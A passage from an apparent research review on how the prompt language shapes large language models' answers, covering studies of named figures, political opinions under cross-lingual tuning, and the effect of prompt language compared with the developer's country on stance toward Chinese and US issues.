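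The models' answers varied more by language for poets, writers and political figures than for scientists. In most languages, models named Gandhi more often than any other political figure, but Mao Zedong led in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Of these exceptions, only Mao in Chinese looks like a local answer. If the models had simply guessed the user's country, a Russian or Soviet leader would have been a more natural choice in Russian.

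Agreement between languages was also higher when their vocabularies were more similar, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 depending on the model. This is consistent with the training experiments in which shared words helped knowledge transfer between languages. But it could also be because people who speak similar languages admire the same figures. The study did not count any text, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

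An effect of coverage should be easiest to find in rankings of fame, because the amount of text about a person is close to a measure of how famous they are. So much agreement between languages suggests either that a few people dominate the text in every language or that transfer from English is strong. It also means that the top of an issue ranking is likely to be stable across languages. Asked an open question about the world's biggest problems, a model would probably mention climate change in every language, and its answers would differ on less prominent problems, such as Chagas disease.

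The study recorded which people each answer named, but not their order. If models named dementia, malaria and Chagas in both English and Spanish, the same method would report perfect agreement, even if malaria and Chagas swapped places. English answers contained 7.9 names on average and Arabic ones 4.1. The main results also combine all five adjectives, so they can't show whether language affects "most important" differently from "most famous".

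*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* used scores from 0 to 10, which can reveal smaller changes. Translating the prompts for France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic typically changed the scores for state and society, averaged over four models, by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, less than the differences between models. There was no second English run for comparison, so some of that change may be chance.

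The method encouraged agreement. The prompts described what each range of scores meant. For the state, for example, 3 to 4 meant limited reach and contested control. The models also received their scores for earlier decades, which kept them from drifting far. The comparison used averages over the four models, so opposite changes in two models would have cancelled out. An experimenter could get similar agreement on issues by telling the model exactly how to weigh deaths, disability and future risk, but that would remove much of the judgement that coverage might influence.

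### The stage of training at which differences arise

If a model's answers differ between languages, the difference could come from its original training text or from later tuning. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) compared "unaligned" and "aligned" models in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* Their "unaligned" models had already gone through ordinary instruction tuning and lacked only the extra political training that the researchers added.

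One study began with 15 models and 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models gave consistent enough answers to reworded statements to be worth analysing. Overall, answers in the other languages were not significantly further left or right than those in English. They did differ on a few single issues. For instance, answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more in favour of environmental protection.

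The researchers then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, to agree with either left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. They used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and no text in the other four languages. The models' opinions still shifted by similar amounts in all five languages.

This shows that tuning in one language can change answers in the others, but not that tuning caused the agreement in the first place. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the dominance of English in the original text or the multilingual tuning afterwards, and they can't tell which. Finding out would require the same test on base models, which is difficult because Labat and colleagues found that small base models answer such questions very inconsistently. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic as making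 a similar suggestion about Claude, that uneven training data could be why its expressed values vary by language.

The experiment makes it more plausible that tuning in English could hide an effect of Spanish coverage on issue rankings. Similar rankings in different languages from a finished model are therefore weak evidence about its training text.

The small differences in this study seem to conflict with the large ones in *Clash of Languages*. The choice of languages is not the whole reason, because *Clash of Languages* found that neutral writing on healthcare was about 1.0 points apart in English and German, against 1.67 for the widest gap between any two languages on any topic. The form of the answer probably matters more. A full article can show a slight change of emphasis that an agree-or-disagree answer can't. Choosing between two problems is more like agreeing or disagreeing with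 a statement, so it may show less difference between languages than an essay on the world's problems would.

### Prompt language and the developer's country

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effect of prompt language with that of a model's country of origin. They chose 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Two American models and two Chinese models wrote letters, reports, stories and other texts about each issue in English and Chinese. Another model sorted the texts by stance, from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

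The table shows how often the texts were entirely favourable.

| Model | China issues: English | China issues: Chinese | US issues: English | US issues: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

Every model wrote entirely favourably more often in Chinese, even about the United States. The average rise was about 17 percentage points on China issues and 6 on US issues, so roughly a third of the rise on China issues could be a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese, which would not affect a ranking. The rest is specific to China, although the two sets of issues came from different countries' news and may differ in other ways.

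Critical texts showed a different pattern. Switching to Chinese raised the share of mostly or entirely critical texts on US issues from about 19% to 30% for both Chinese models, but lowered it slightly for both American ones.

Overall, changing the language altered the mix of stances somewhat more than changing the model's country of origin. Language tended to matter more on China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the response to COVID-19, while origin mattered more on most US issues, such as US economic policy and influence in Latin America. Lim and Röttger think differences between the English and Chinese training text are a plausible cause. They note that they can't separate a model's origin from the text its developer chose or from later tuning.

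Kim and Kim (2025) found something similar in a much smaller test of older models. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, they asked models developed for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English speakers about "your country", such as its name or dialling code. The answers mostly followed the language of the question instead of the model's main training language. On four territorial and historical disputes in East Asia, however, the Korean model usually favoured Korea's position whatever the prompt language. The Chinese model favoured China less consistently, and the Japanese model showed no clear preference for Japan.

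Both studies suggest that the prompt language will change an issue ranking most for problems closely tied to the places where people speak that language, and that the change may depend on the model's developer. A Chinese prompt might change the rank of air pollution in China more than the rank of malaria. However, Chinese coverage, local relevance and a guess about the user's location would all shift the rank of air pollution in China in the same direction, so a large change would be weak evidence of which one was responsible.
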